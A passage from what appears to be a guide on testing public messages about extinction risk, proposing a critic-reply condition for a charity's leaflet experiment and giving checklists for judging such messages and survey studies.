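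The charity can prepare for this by adding a group that reads the leaflet and then a reply, and another that reads only the reply. With 1,560 people in each of the four groups, including the control, the test would need 6,240 people. A sceptic of extinction risk should write the reply. Engagious tested an opposing script, but by its own account the script contained "a wide variety of weak arguments", and people didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy, so the result shows little about how the warning would fare against an able critic. Some people could see the reply two weeks after the leaflet, since the delay may change the result.

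If readers still remember the survey's finding correctly but worry less after reading the reply, the message may have succeeded in teaching them, even though a campaigner would count the drop in worry as a loss.

### A checklist

These questions are for judging someone else's message or study. A "no" to any of them should limit what people conclude from the work, but it doesn't make the work worthless.

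For a message:

1. Does every factual claim go no further than its source? Check at least one number.
2. Does each probability come with the people who gave it, the event, the period and the assumptions?
3. Does the writer keep the evidence separate from the policy she wants?
4. Does she say what could reduce the danger, without promising more than she knows?
5. Does she say who paid for the message and who would gain from it?
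6. Could supporters of either party accept the facts without accepting the other party's programme?

For a study:

1. Did the researchers assign people to messages at random and include a control group?
2. Did they register their questions, sample size and main outcome before they began, and do the published results match?
3. Do they explain how they found participants, and avoid treating a paid panel as the whole public?
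4. Did at least 1,560 people see each version, if they claim to have ruled out a five-point effect?
5. Did at least 6,250 people from the two parties see each version, if they claim that the message doesn't polarise? And did they compare the two parties' effects directly?
6. Did the questions offer a fair alternative and a "not sure" option?
7. Did they measure whether readers understood the claim, as well as how worried they became?
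8. Did they question people again weeks later, and test the message against a strong reply?
9. Did the sponsor promise to publish the results whatever they were, and has it published its other tests?
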